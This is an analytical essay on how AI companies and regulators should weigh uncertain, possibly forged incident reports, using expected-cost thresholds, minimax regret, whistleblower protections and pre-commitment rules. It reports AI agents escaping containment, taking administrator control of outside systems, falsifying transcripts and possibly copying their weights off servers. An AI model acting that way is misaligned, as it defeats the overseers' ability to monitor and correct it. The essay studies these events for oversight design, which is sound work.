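
A reviewer who already knows the cause will almost always think the operator wasted time investigating. This hindsight bias could also distort an inquiry into an AI incident, so reviewers should judge an incident team by the evidence it had at the time, including when it suspended a model over a report that proved false.

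Ruzbahani then trained decision rules on both kinds of score and measured each rule's regret, meaning how much worse its choice was than the best available action. On the stress set, the rule trained on what operators knew had 11% less regret than the one trained with the true cause known, and 27% less in ambiguous decisions without a backup. He found no clear difference with a backup or in the ordinary set. Rules trained to commit to whichever cause the evidence favored generally did worse than either.

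In a later exploratory test, he tried a simple threshold rule that traced the link unless one cause was already probable enough, then made the matching repair. It did only slightly better than a fixed policy of investigating first, and much worse than the best trained rule. When he used the threshold only to decide whether to investigate and let the trained rule choose the action, most of the gap disappeared. A simple threshold may therefore be good enough for deciding when to stop investigating, but choosing what to do next needs more care.

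The study supports quick, easy checks, but it can't show how often they would help with AI reports, because the plant's operators had a nearly conclusive two-minute test and nobody forged the evidence. Even under those conditions, gathering more evidence was the best choice in only a third of the most ambiguous decisions.

### When nobody knows the probability or the harm

The 2% in the bank case depends on invented figures, and a real company's figures would be little better. It assumes that one report in 1,000 is true, but reasonable people could also defend one in 10,000 or one in 100. At one in 10,000, p falls to 0.2% and the company should do nothing. At one in 100, p rises to 17%, which exceeds even the threshold for withdrawal.

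*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes two ways to choose an action without settling on a probability. One is maximin, which picks the action with the least bad worst outcome. At worst, suspending the model costs the company $50 million and waiting leads to $5 billion in damage, so the company suspends. It would do the same for any report that could conceivably be true, so maximin can't help it decide which reports to act on.

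Under minimax regret, the decision-maker picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suspending the model has a regret of $50 million if the report is false, while waiting has a regret of $4.95 billion if it is true. The company therefore again suspends the model, and it would likewise prefer withdrawal to doing nothing. With no limits on p, minimax regret favors any action that costs less than half the harm it averts.

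The method becomes more useful when people can agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts that p lies between 0.2% and 17%:

| Choice | Largest expected regret from acting (p = 0.2%) | Largest expected regret from not acting (p = 17%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or do nothing | $40 million | $790 million | Suspend |
| Withdraw or do nothing | $490 million | $340 million | Do not withdraw |

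The company reaches the same decisions as before, although its highest estimate of p is more than 80 times its lowest. A shortcut is to compare K/H with the midpoint of its range for p, here 8.5%. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same midpoint rule for a choice between an existing policy and a new one.

The midpoint depends heavily on the highest estimate. If one adviser persuades the group to raise the top of the range to 30%, the midpoint passes 15% and the company withdraws the model. Manski insists that the list of possibilities be credible and rest on plausible theory and available data, so anyone who wants to widen the range should have to give a reason.

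*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when two actions are available and either might be better, minimax regret always leads to a random choice between them if that is allowed. In the bank case, the company would withdraw the model with a probability of 41%. This reduces the largest expected regret, but withdrawing a product at random would be hard to justify to customers.

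In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed action, test it against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails, and then try to fix its weaknesses. The research organization RAND developed the method for "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as a situation in which people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

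In the bank case, the company might vary p, H and K over wide ranges. The suspension isn't worth its cost if p is 2% and H is below about $2.5 billion, or if H is $5 billion and p is below 1%. The company could then look for an action that is worth its cost across more of these values. Suppose it can block the model from connecting to outside networks but leave the rest of the service running, and that this costs $2.5 million and averts half the damage. If H is $5 billion, the block is worth its cost when p is above 0.1%, a threshold below even the most skeptical estimate of p. The company could block the connections at once and suspend the whole model if independent evidence arrived.

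This approach still requires estimates, because someone has to choose the ranges, but it may let people who disagree about the danger agree on an action. Mengesha makes a similar argument for using it in AI companies' safety policies, saying that companies and governments that can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to a given warning.

### Do extreme stakes justify acting on any rumor?

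The K/H formula seems to have the absurd consequence that anyone who wants a shutdown could justify one by describing a big enough disaster. Suppose a rumor spreads that a model is about to cause $5 trillion in damage. The threshold for a $50 million suspension falls to 0.001%, or one in 100,000, and almost any message would meet it. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an impossibly large reward in return.

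One reply is that the probability p that a report is true should fall as the claimed harm H rises, because enormous disasters are rarer than small ones and anyone can exaggerate the harm. This helps, but nobody has shown that p falls fast enough to offset the growth in H. Assuming that it does for every report would also be a mistake, since a detailed warning from someone with access to the system may deserve attention because the danger is so large.

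H is only the harm the action would avert, which may be much less than the harm the rumor describes. A weekend suspension does little about a model that is already running on someone else's computers. Engineers who have only a vague rumor have nothing to search for or repair, so they would probably switch the model back on unchanged two days later.

The best objection to acting on very unlikely dangers is that emergency action can itself contribute to a disaster. Security teams may lose a tool they need, or staff who have seen 50 false alarms may ignore a real one. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Suppose each suspension has a direct cost K and a small probability e of causing a loss as large as H, the loss it is meant to prevent. Its expected cost is then K + eH, so the danger's probability must exceed K/H + e to justify suspension.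 This threshold can't fall below e, however large H becomes.

If e is 0.1%, the threshold for the $5 trillion case is 0.101%. A typical report with a one-in-1,000 chance of being true is just below that threshold, while the detailed message at 2% is well above it. e is at least as hard to estimate as p, and a company could inflate it to excuse doing nothing. But leaving e out means assuming that an emergency shutdown can never contribute to a disaster.

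The threshold is still usable despite the objection, but not with a large H and an ordinary estimate of K. Very high stakes are still a good reason to act on weak evidence when the action takes few resources and does little damage if the report is false. A company can preserve its logs after every report, and it can cut a model's outside connections on fairly weak evidence. But before it shuts down a service that hospitals and security teams rely on, it should have evidence that distinguishes the report from the many others it could receive.

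## What changes when someone may be trying to set off the rule or discredit it?

In the bank case, the 2% probability that the anonymous warning was true depended on one detail, an internal error message that appears in 40% of true reports and 2% of false ones. The message was useful evidence only because the senders of false reports weren't trying to include it. If the company publishes a rule that it will suspend a model when a report quotes such a message, anyone who wants a suspension can forge one.

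People can also exploit a published threshold by staying below it, as money launderers do. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so launderers split large deposits into smaller ones, as Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. In 1996 the US government added a second kind of report, for anything a bank considers suspicious. It deliberately left “suspicious” vague so that criminals couldn't be sure of avoiding a report.

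### How forgeries discredit true reports

Suppose forgers learn the wording of the error message, and it now appears in 20% of false reports instead of 2%. It still appears in 40% of true ones, so its likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. The odds that a report quoting it is true fall to 2 to 999, which puts p at about 0.2%, below the 1% threshold for suspending the model. The company should therefore stop suspending the model on this evidence. It will then also ignore true reports that quote the message, because they look the same as the forged ones.

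Far fewer forgeries would be enough. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are true, and 40 of those quote the message. About 2,000 false reports from people who are honestly mistaken also quote it. Another 2,000 from forgers would push p just below 1%. Without the forgeries, p was only about twice the action threshold, and the company would have the same small margin with any rule whose trigger barely clears that threshold.

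A forger may want to provoke a response, or to make the company ignore later warnings that are real. A rival or an extortionist might want the model offline for a weekend, and one convincing message could cost the company $50 million. Criminals who planned to attack banks on a Friday could spend the previous month sending false warnings about the attack. A single false warning might be enough if they waited for the company to suspend the model and then published proof that the warning was fake, because executives would probably hesitate the next time.

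One threshold can't easily protect a company against both forgers who want to set off its rule and forgers who want to discredit it. If the company demands more evidence after a hoax, it becomes harder to provoke but more likely to miss a real attack, which is what the second group wants.

### How an inspection can expose the person who asked for it

People accused in reports also study how an authority responds. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, models this with three players. A principal, such as a regulator, can intervene against misbehavior. An agent, such as a manager at an AI company, may misbehave. A monitor, such as an engineer on the manager's team, sees what the manager does and can send the regulator an unverifiable message. The manager can threaten to punish the engineer if the regulator intervenes.

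If the regulator inspects the company after every report and never otherwise, an inspection proves that the engineer made a report. The manager can therefore threaten to fire her if an inspector ever arrives. She stays silent, no inspector comes, and he never has to carry out the threat. The regulator receives no reports and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

The best policy in the model is to garble the information by responding to only some reports and sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything. Suppose the regulator inspects with a probability of 60% after a report and 20% without one. Reporting then raises the engineer's risk of being fired by 40 percentage points instead of 100. Carrying out his threat would also hurt the manager more, since he would have to fire silent engineers after one quiet period in five. The regulator fails to act on some true reports, but it receives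 reports it would otherwise never have seen.

Field evidence supports the idea. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a manager who saw a complaint couldn't be sure the worker had made it. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5%, and of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%.

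The survey itself has to give workers deniability, rather than rely on them to create it. In a standard technique called randomized response, people follow a private coin toss that sometimes tells them to answer yes regardless of the truth. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that this shouldn't help, because someone who fears retaliation can ignore the coin and answer no. In their laboratory experiments, having the survey record some complaints automatically did better than asking directly.

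In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider the problem at AI companies, where employees and contractors are likely to see many risks first. They assume that the auditor keeps reports secret but that the company can see whom the auditor investigates. They require that adding or removing one report change the probability of any pattern of audits by no more than a fixed amount, δ. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits can raise a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most five percentage points.

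The simplest way to meet this standard is to audit a random company some of the time and the company with the most reports the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that this method is nearly useless. With ten companies and a δ of 0.1, it audits the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for purely random audits. They instead add random noise to a running count of reports about each company and audit the company with the highest noisy count. This worked much better in their simulations, and the theory predicts few errors when one company is well ahead of the others.

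The same limit prevents a forger's single message from raising the chance of an audit by more than δ. But it also applies to a single true warning, even though an emergency rule may have to act on one. If one person sends several reports, the protection and the limit on forgers both weaken in proportion to the number sent.

This approach is therefore better suited to routine inspections than to shutdowns. In the bank case, preserving the usage logs costs $10,000, so the company could do it on randomly chosen days and nobody could infer that an employee had complained. Suspending the AI model at random for the same purpose would cost $50 million each time. The theoretical model behind this approach is also mainly about people who are too frightened to speak, which describes an engineer on a small team much better than an anonymous stranger.

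### How penalties for silence can produce too many reports

An authority can also receive so many reports that they stop being informative. In Takáts's model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and gets a high or low signal of how suspicious each one is. It can report a transaction to the government but can't convey how suspicious it was. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank for not reporting money laundering that the government proves, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

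The bank files a report when reporting costs less than the expected fine for staying silent. Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a transaction that raises little suspicion is laundering and the government proves it. If the fine is $500,000, staying silent costs the bank $50 on average, so it doesn't report. Raising the fine to $5 million raises that average to $500, so the bank reports the transaction and every other one like it.

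Once the bank reports everything, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, because it still doesn't know where to look. Moderate fines make banks pay attention and raise the number of successful prosecutions. Very high fines bring that number back down to where it would be without fines, and society is worse off because it also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts recommends charging banks a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others less useful. He also finds that fines for failing to report should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to get caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it careful.

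US data fit the model. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, raised its total fines for failing to file them from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

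But these are national trends over a few years in which much else changed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, on individual Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspections led the banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Pressure to report can evidently produce useful reports too, so the flood that Takáts describes is possible but not certain.

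His argument applies only partly to AI companies. He calls banks honest informants because they report on their customers. An AI company that reports an incident is usually reporting on itself, and it may have strong reasons to hide what happened. If a regulator cut the fine for concealment to avoid excessive paperwork, companies might not report at all. There are also few leading AI developers, so a regulator can phone one and ask how serious a report is, which the government in the model can't do.

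The model fits better where one party watches another. A cloud provider that faced heavy fines for missing a customer's dangerous training run, but none for false alarms, would have good reason to report every large customer. Similarly, an engineer inside a company who is blamed for missed incidents but not for false alarms may set a monitor to alert on almost anything, and the people on call will learn to ignore it. A developer might welcome a rule that required it to report every anomaly, since it could comply and still hide a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones.

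### What a second report adds

A company that doubts one report can look for another. If two independent writers each quote the error message, the company multiplies their likelihood ratios of 20 to get 400. The odds become 400 to 999 and p rises to about 29%, well above the 10% threshold for withdrawing the model. If one forger sent both reports, p stays at 2%, because someone who quoted the error message in the first report would also quote it in the second.

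The company usually won't know which of these has happened. The table shows how p changes with the chance that the two messages share a source, assuming that this chance is the same whether or not the danger is real and that messages from one source contain the same details.

| Chance of a shared source | Combined likelihood ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 29% |
| 10% | 78 | 7% |
| 50% | 27 | 3% |
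| Certain | 20 | 2% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared source takes p below the threshold for withdrawal. Two unrelated false reports would both quote the message only 1 time in 2,500, so if both reports are false, one person probably wrote them. The company can justify withdrawing the model only if it gets the chance of a shared source below about 6%.

Investigators can test whether reports are independent by asking each sender separately how they learned of the danger. If both accounts lead back to the same screenshot, there is only one source. Investigators can also ask about something that the first report left out and the company can check, such as when the suspicious requests began. A genuine witness is more likely to know the answer than someone who copied the report. Shared mistakes also suggest copying. Two people who misspell a server's name in the same way have probably read the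 same text. Records made before the first report became public are especially valuable because nobody could have copied them from it.

The match that identified the attacker of Hugging Face passes these tests, because neither company could have taken its evidence from the other.

Two honest sources can also share an error without either copying the other. If an AI agent has falsified its transcript, two reviewers or two automated monitors may make the same mistake when they read it. Network records from a separate machine would be better corroboration than a third reviewer.

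A rule that always requires several witnesses can also make their reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who could abuse several people and faces severe punishment if enough of them report him. He has reason not to abuse more than one, so a real victim expects that nobody else was abused. Potential accusers therefore base their decisions more on whether they expect others to report, and less on what they know. In the model, their reports can become almost uninformative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result when a court adds up separate accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offense.

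If an AI company knew that a regulator would act only on reports from two insiders, it could likewise let only one team see the results of any dangerous test. This is a guess about how companies would behave, but they can easily limit access and often have legitimate security reasons to do so. One remedy in Pei and Strulovici's model is to reduce the punishment. For incident reports, that suggests requiring two sources only for drastic actions and letting one source trigger a search of the records.

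Colleagues' silence is also weak evidence that a report is false. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's health service, assumes that investigating every report isn't worthwhile and that genuine reports tend to attract more support from colleagues than vexatious ones. Support is then evidence that a report is genuine. But if colleagues fear for their jobs, many true reports will have little support too, so the level of support is weaker evidence either way.

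### Verifying the sender and raising the cost of a forgery

A company can give its employees, suppliers and monitoring systems digital keys and check that each report carries a valid signature. This prevents a stranger from posing as an insider. It doesn't show whether an insider is telling the truth, and it fails if someone steals a key, much as hackers once misused the Associated Press's real Twitter account. The main drawback is lost reports, because customers and victims have no key and employees may not trust a system that identifies them. Some cryptographic systems can prove that a sender belongs to a group without revealing which member sent the report, but this offers little protection on a team of four.

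The company can also ask for evidence that an honest reporter can supply easily and a forger can't. If a report claims that people could make a model misbehave, the ideal evidence is a set of prompts that works when the company tries it, because nobody can fake that and the check may take only minutes. No equivalent test exists for a claim about what a model did last Thursday. Long documents and logs used to serve this purpose, but AI has made them easy to forge.

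The reporter could also put money at risk. Cooter and Emons, in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, propose that witnesses post a bond, which they forfeit if later events prove their testimony inaccurate. If a rival would gain $5 million from a weekend suspension, and there is a 50% chance that investigators would later prove its report false, the bond would have to exceed $10 million to deter the rival. A large company could post that much, but an engineer couldn't. If the facts never emerge, nobody can say whether the reporter should get the money back.

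Small fees like those Takáts recommends would discourage careless mass reporting. They would hardly bother someone who hoped to cause $50 million in damage.

### Penalties for lying, and the witnesses they deter

A penalty for knowingly filing false reports also frightens honest people, who may worry that nobody will believe them. The next table again covers the reports that quote the error message, out of 100,000 in all. It assumes a penalty deters the same share of honest people whether they are right or mistaken.

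| Situation | True reports | Honest mistakes | Forgeries | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgers | 40 | 2,000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Forgers, no penalty | 40 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 0.2% |
| Penalty deters 95% of forgers and 30% of honest people | 28 | 1,400 | 900 | 1.2% |
| Penalty deters 95% of forgers and 60% of honest people | 16 | 800 | 900 | 0.9% |

In the third row, the penalty loses the company 12 true warnings but lets it act on the other 28. Without the penalty, it would have ignored all 40. In the last row, the penalty deters just as many forgers, but it also deters so many honest reporters that p is again below 1% and the company ignores everyone. The company can use the remaining reports only if at least a little under half of the honest reporters are still willing to speak.

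The forgers who matter most may also be the hardest to deter. A foreign intelligence service or an untraceable hoaxer has little to fear from a perjury charge. An employee who signs her name has much more to lose, so a carelessly written law against false reports could easily deter more honest witnesses than liars.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) studies how penalties interact with rewards for whistleblowers. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Buccirossi and colleagues write that fabricated reports, which critics expect such rewards to attract, haven't been a major problem in the United States. They argue that large rewards need to be balanced by severe penalties for deliberate lies. If employers can retaliate in ways a court can't see, nobody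 reports when the reward is below a certain minimum.

In the model, whistleblowers never report if the court demands too much proof, because they expect to lose. If it demands too little, they report whether or not the company has done anything wrong, so the company has no reason to avoid wrongdoing. More accurate courts are the only improvement in the model without a downside, apart from their cost. That is discouraging for AI incidents, because the evidence is often incomplete and the developer may hold most of it. A court that wrongly convicted one honest engineer of inventing an incident could deter many others from reporting.

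Other research on false statements also supports moderation. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* finds that lax defamation laws fail to stop frivolous accusations and strict ones deter true criticism, so people can't rely much on what they hear under either. Emons (2005), in *Perjury versus Truth Revelation*, shows that a penalty designed to make witnesses tell the truth would give a judge little testimony, though of high quality. A court might accept that tradeoff, but an incident team with a few hours to act probably shouldn't, because it can check doubtful reports if people submit them.

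Penalties can also make the remaining reports more persuasive, which Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, call a "warming effect". This helps honest reporters and may encourage some to speak, but it also helps any forger who isn't afraid of the penalty. In laboratory experiments, *The Credibility Effect* found that defamation law made people trust reports more, which caused unintended harm when the reports were false.

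### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping the trigger secret makes it harder for forgers to aim for, though a patient forger may still work it out by sending different messages and watching which ones get a reaction. Secrecy leaves honest reporters unsure what to send, and outsiders can't check whether the company followed its own rule. Vague rules also frighten people who have a duty to report. American banks, for example, couldn't be sure what counted as suspicious, so reporting too much was the safer choice.

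A company can avoid much of this by publishing the rule but keeping secret the markers that make a report credible. It could say that it will suspend a model when the probability of serious harm exceeds 1%, and explain what kinds of evidence it wants, without revealing that it gives special weight to a certain error message. It could also plant a slightly different version of that message in each internal system. If a report quoted one, the company could tell which system the sender, or whoever leaked it to the sender, had seen it in. This could help identify an honest employee who wanted to stay anonymous, so the company would have to keep the result from her managers.

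Randomizing the response is less attractive. If the company tossed a coin before each suspension, it would halve a forger's chance of success, but also the expected damage averted in real attacks. When p is above the threshold, acting every time has a lower expected loss than acting half the time. Randomizing helps only if it deters enough forgers, and a forger who can send a message with no effort would probably still send it at even odds.

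### Responses that give a forger little

The safest response to a report that may be forged is one that gives the forger little benefit. In the bank case, blocking the model's outside connections has a threshold of 0.1%, so it is still justified after forgeries have lowered p to 0.2%. A forger who hoped to take the model offline causes a much smaller disruption. A forger who wants the company to ignore warnings altogether needs about 38,000 forgeries per 100,000 ordinary reports to push p below 0.1%, compared with 2,000 to prevent a suspension.

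A smaller response gives weaker protection if the report is true. Blocking connections would still leave half of the $5 billion in damage. Repeated blocks also add up, since 20 of them cost as much as one suspension. A company can limit the total by ending each block automatically after a few hours unless new evidence arrives from a source the first sender couldn't reach.

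## Why decide in advance, and when should a rule be overridden?

Someone who forges an incident report benefits from knowing how the company will respond, so a company needs a good reason to fix its response in advance. The usual reason is that people choose badly during an emergency and can predict that they will. If so, a company may do better by following a rule it wrote when things were calm than by relying on whoever is in charge when a report arrives.

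### The case for binding oneself

The case for deciding in advance depends on the decider being short of time. In June 2026 officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable down. That is enough time to carry out a plan, but hardly enough to work out how much harm a suspension would cause, how much it would prevent and who has the authority to order it.

Whoever decides will probably also have money or standing at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He had a reason to stress the pressure, since he was defending the decision to drop the pause, but few companies would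 want to admit to it.

Officials may be biased in the other direction, since they lose little from a shutdown and may take the blame for missing a real incident. A rule can restrain them too, by specifying what evidence is not enough to justify a shutdown.

Someone who doesn't want to act can nearly always find a reason to doubt an AI incident report. Screenshots may be forged, and an alarming transcript may come from a test. If the company has decided beforehand what will trigger action, it is harder to use such doubts as an excuse.

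The weakest premise in the argument for deciding in advance is that a rule's author can foresee an emergency well enough to choose better than the person facing it. Most objections to fixed rules start from the fact that this person has information the author lacked.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people limit their own future choices in private life. In a 1984 essay on self-command, he described a Denver clinic for cocaine addicts. A doctor being treated there could write a letter to his licensing board confessing his addiction, and leave it with the clinic. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. The doctor couldn't change a test result by arguing, and the clinic had nothing to gain from accepting his excuses.

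Schelling's earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side then has to adjust. This works only on opponents who want to avoid the threatened response. If a company is certain to suspend its model after an incident report, that might deter a criminal who needs the model, but it would encourage someone to forge a report to take the model offline. Commitment is therefore a more reliable safeguard against the company's own second thoughts than against outsiders.

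### Plans that look wrong when the moment arrives

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan can look wrong when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody is rushed or biased. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood protection. People build there anyway because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost and the government will pay.

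An AI company's customers may behave like those homeowners. In the bank case, the threshold for a $50 million suspension was a 1% chance of danger, so a 2% chance was enough to justify it. Suppose the suspension costs $50 million only if hospitals and other customers have a tested backup, and $150 million if they don't. Without backups the threshold rises to 3%, so at a 2% chance the company should leave the model running. Customers who expect this have no reason to pay for backups, so the cost stays high.

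If the company can convince customers beforehand that it will suspend the model on such evidence, they will buy backups, and the suspension will then do more good than harm. Good judgment when the report arrives can't achieve this, because customers will have decided months earlier whether to buy backups. They also have to believe the company, and they have little reason to if it can quietly drop the rule.

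### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which specify in advance what people must do, and standards, which leave someone to decide afterward what a general duty required in a particular case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write than standards, because the author has to decide the answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because each person has to guess what the standard requires and a court has to decide it again for each case. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when similar situations come up often, and standards when situations are rare or varied. People are also more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is.

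Serious AI emergencies are rare and varied, which seems to favor standards over detailed rules, but expensive delays can make a rule the better choice. Suppose a company can write a detailed rule for $2 million, or apply a standard at a cost of $100,000 in staff time per serious report. Counting only these costs, the rule recovers its cost after 20 reports. But if applying the standard takes six hours, the delay adds about $10 million in expected damage in the bank case, so the rule recovers its cost on the first report.

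"Imminent catastrophic harm" is a standard. If it were the trigger for cutting a model's outside connections, staff who received the invented Friday message about an escaped model would have to decide whether an escaped copy would cause a catastrophe, how soon, and how sure they needed to be. An executive eager to cut the connections and one reluctant to do so could both cite the phrase to justify their choice.

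An example of a rule is to cut the network connections if two independent logs show an unauthorized copy of the model. To apply it, an engineer checks whether the record of who has read the model's weights and the internet provider's traffic record both show a huge transfer to an address that isn't on the approved list.

The rule would still produce errors. It would give a false alarm if an employee moved the weights to a new data center before anyone updated the list, and it would miss an agent that gained administrator rights and erased one log. After the July 2026 attack, *But have the weights left the server* asked why anyone should assume that OpenAI would know, or would say, if a model had copied itself off the company's servers. The rule also wouldn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because running code on another company's servers doesn't copy the model.

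A company can combine a rule, which sets the least that staff must do, with a standard, which lets the officer on duty do more if she believes serious harm is imminent.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise governments to begin with broad principles for advanced AI and move toward specific rules later. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Their advice partly assumes that people understand the risks poorly and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Starting with principles is sensible for questions that a regulator and a company can discuss for months, such as how to test a model, but it works less well for decisions that must be made within hours.

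### If-then commitments

The best-known form of pre-commitment in AI governance is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place.

His main example is a model that could give someone without expertise a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that help from it, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Since tests can't show exactly when a model crosses the tripwire, the developer should act when the tests suggest the model is close.

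People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects the protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than testing. But Karnofsky designed these commitments mainly for prevention. A rule about incident reports needs a different trigger because it responds to an event that may already have happened.

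After Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, a change that Karnofsky himself had promoted.

Karnofsky concluded that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought, partly because the evidence about a risk can stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone during such a period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

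This is a strong argument against promising to stop development for months or years on uncertain evidence, but a much weaker one against a rule to preserve logs or cut a connection for a few hours. The pressure he describes came from the size of the penalty for admitting that a model had crossed a line, and a company that would lose only one evening's service has far less reason to deny what its logs show.

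*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. Models have since done this or come close, and the post proposes that companies act as if they had made that commitment. People may have explained away one warning after another, but the imagined trigger was also very loose, since a model could meet it in a contrived test that endangered nobody.

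A trigger can also come too late. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty under which states would act once developers found specified dangerous capabilities. One critic asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop.

### Coordinated pausing

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind rivals that continue. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause together. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the related work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would resume once they had studied the danger and taken adequate precautions. The pauses could be voluntary, agreed by contract, arranged through a shared auditor or required by law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law.

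A shared trigger could make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay invested too little in avoiding catastrophe, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome.

No group of developers has publicly adopted the scheme, but parts of it happened without a plan in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training, and news of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins, much as Alaga and Schuett had hoped. The two companies had no shared test for when to stop or resume.

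Some commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) apply only when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. With this condition, a company need not fear acting alone, but if every company waited for the others, none would start.

### Explaining away an escape attempt

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. Colleagues could suggest that the model had been imitating science fiction, or that something odd about the situation had caused the attempt. They could add that stopping would be very expensive and that competitors wouldn't stop.

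The events at OpenAI partly support him, because the company kept testing after responders found the agents' message board, and again after agents took over the package store. The agents' behavior could be described fairly innocently as cheating on a test. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it out.

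But OpenAI did deactivate the main model after the attack had harmed another company and become public. Shlegeris was writing about evidence that a developer finds on its own, before anyone outside has been hurt. A rule set in advance would be most useful in that situation, because nobody else is pressing the company to act.

### Objections to fixed rules

Nobody in 2025 would have written a rule about agents leaving notes in a package store. Rule writers can partly avoid this problem by describing what a system has reached rather than how it got there. For example, "an agent has administrator control of a system outside its task" would have covered the July takeover. Karnofsky's 2024 paper makes the similar point that many different dangers call for the same protections.

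A company can also follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. If a rule requires two logs to agree, the company can keep only one. It can also add an address to the approved list after the transfer. Even honest people can disagree about what the wording means. Karnofsky reports that some Anthropic staff thought a security standard covered skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, while others thought it didn't. Drills would expose some of these problems. For example, a tester could send a harmless file the size of a model to an unapproved address and see whether anyone cuts the connection.

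One organization's rule can trigger another's. Suppose a company suspends a model on a 2% chance of danger. A government treats the suspension as confirmation of the danger and orders two rivals to suspend theirs, though no new evidence has appeared since the first report. Schelling described a similar danger between nuclear powers, in which each side's fear of a surprise attack gives the other a reason to strike first. Organizations can limit such chains by refusing to count anyone's emergency action as evidence that the report is true, and by letting each action lapse unless new evidence arrives.

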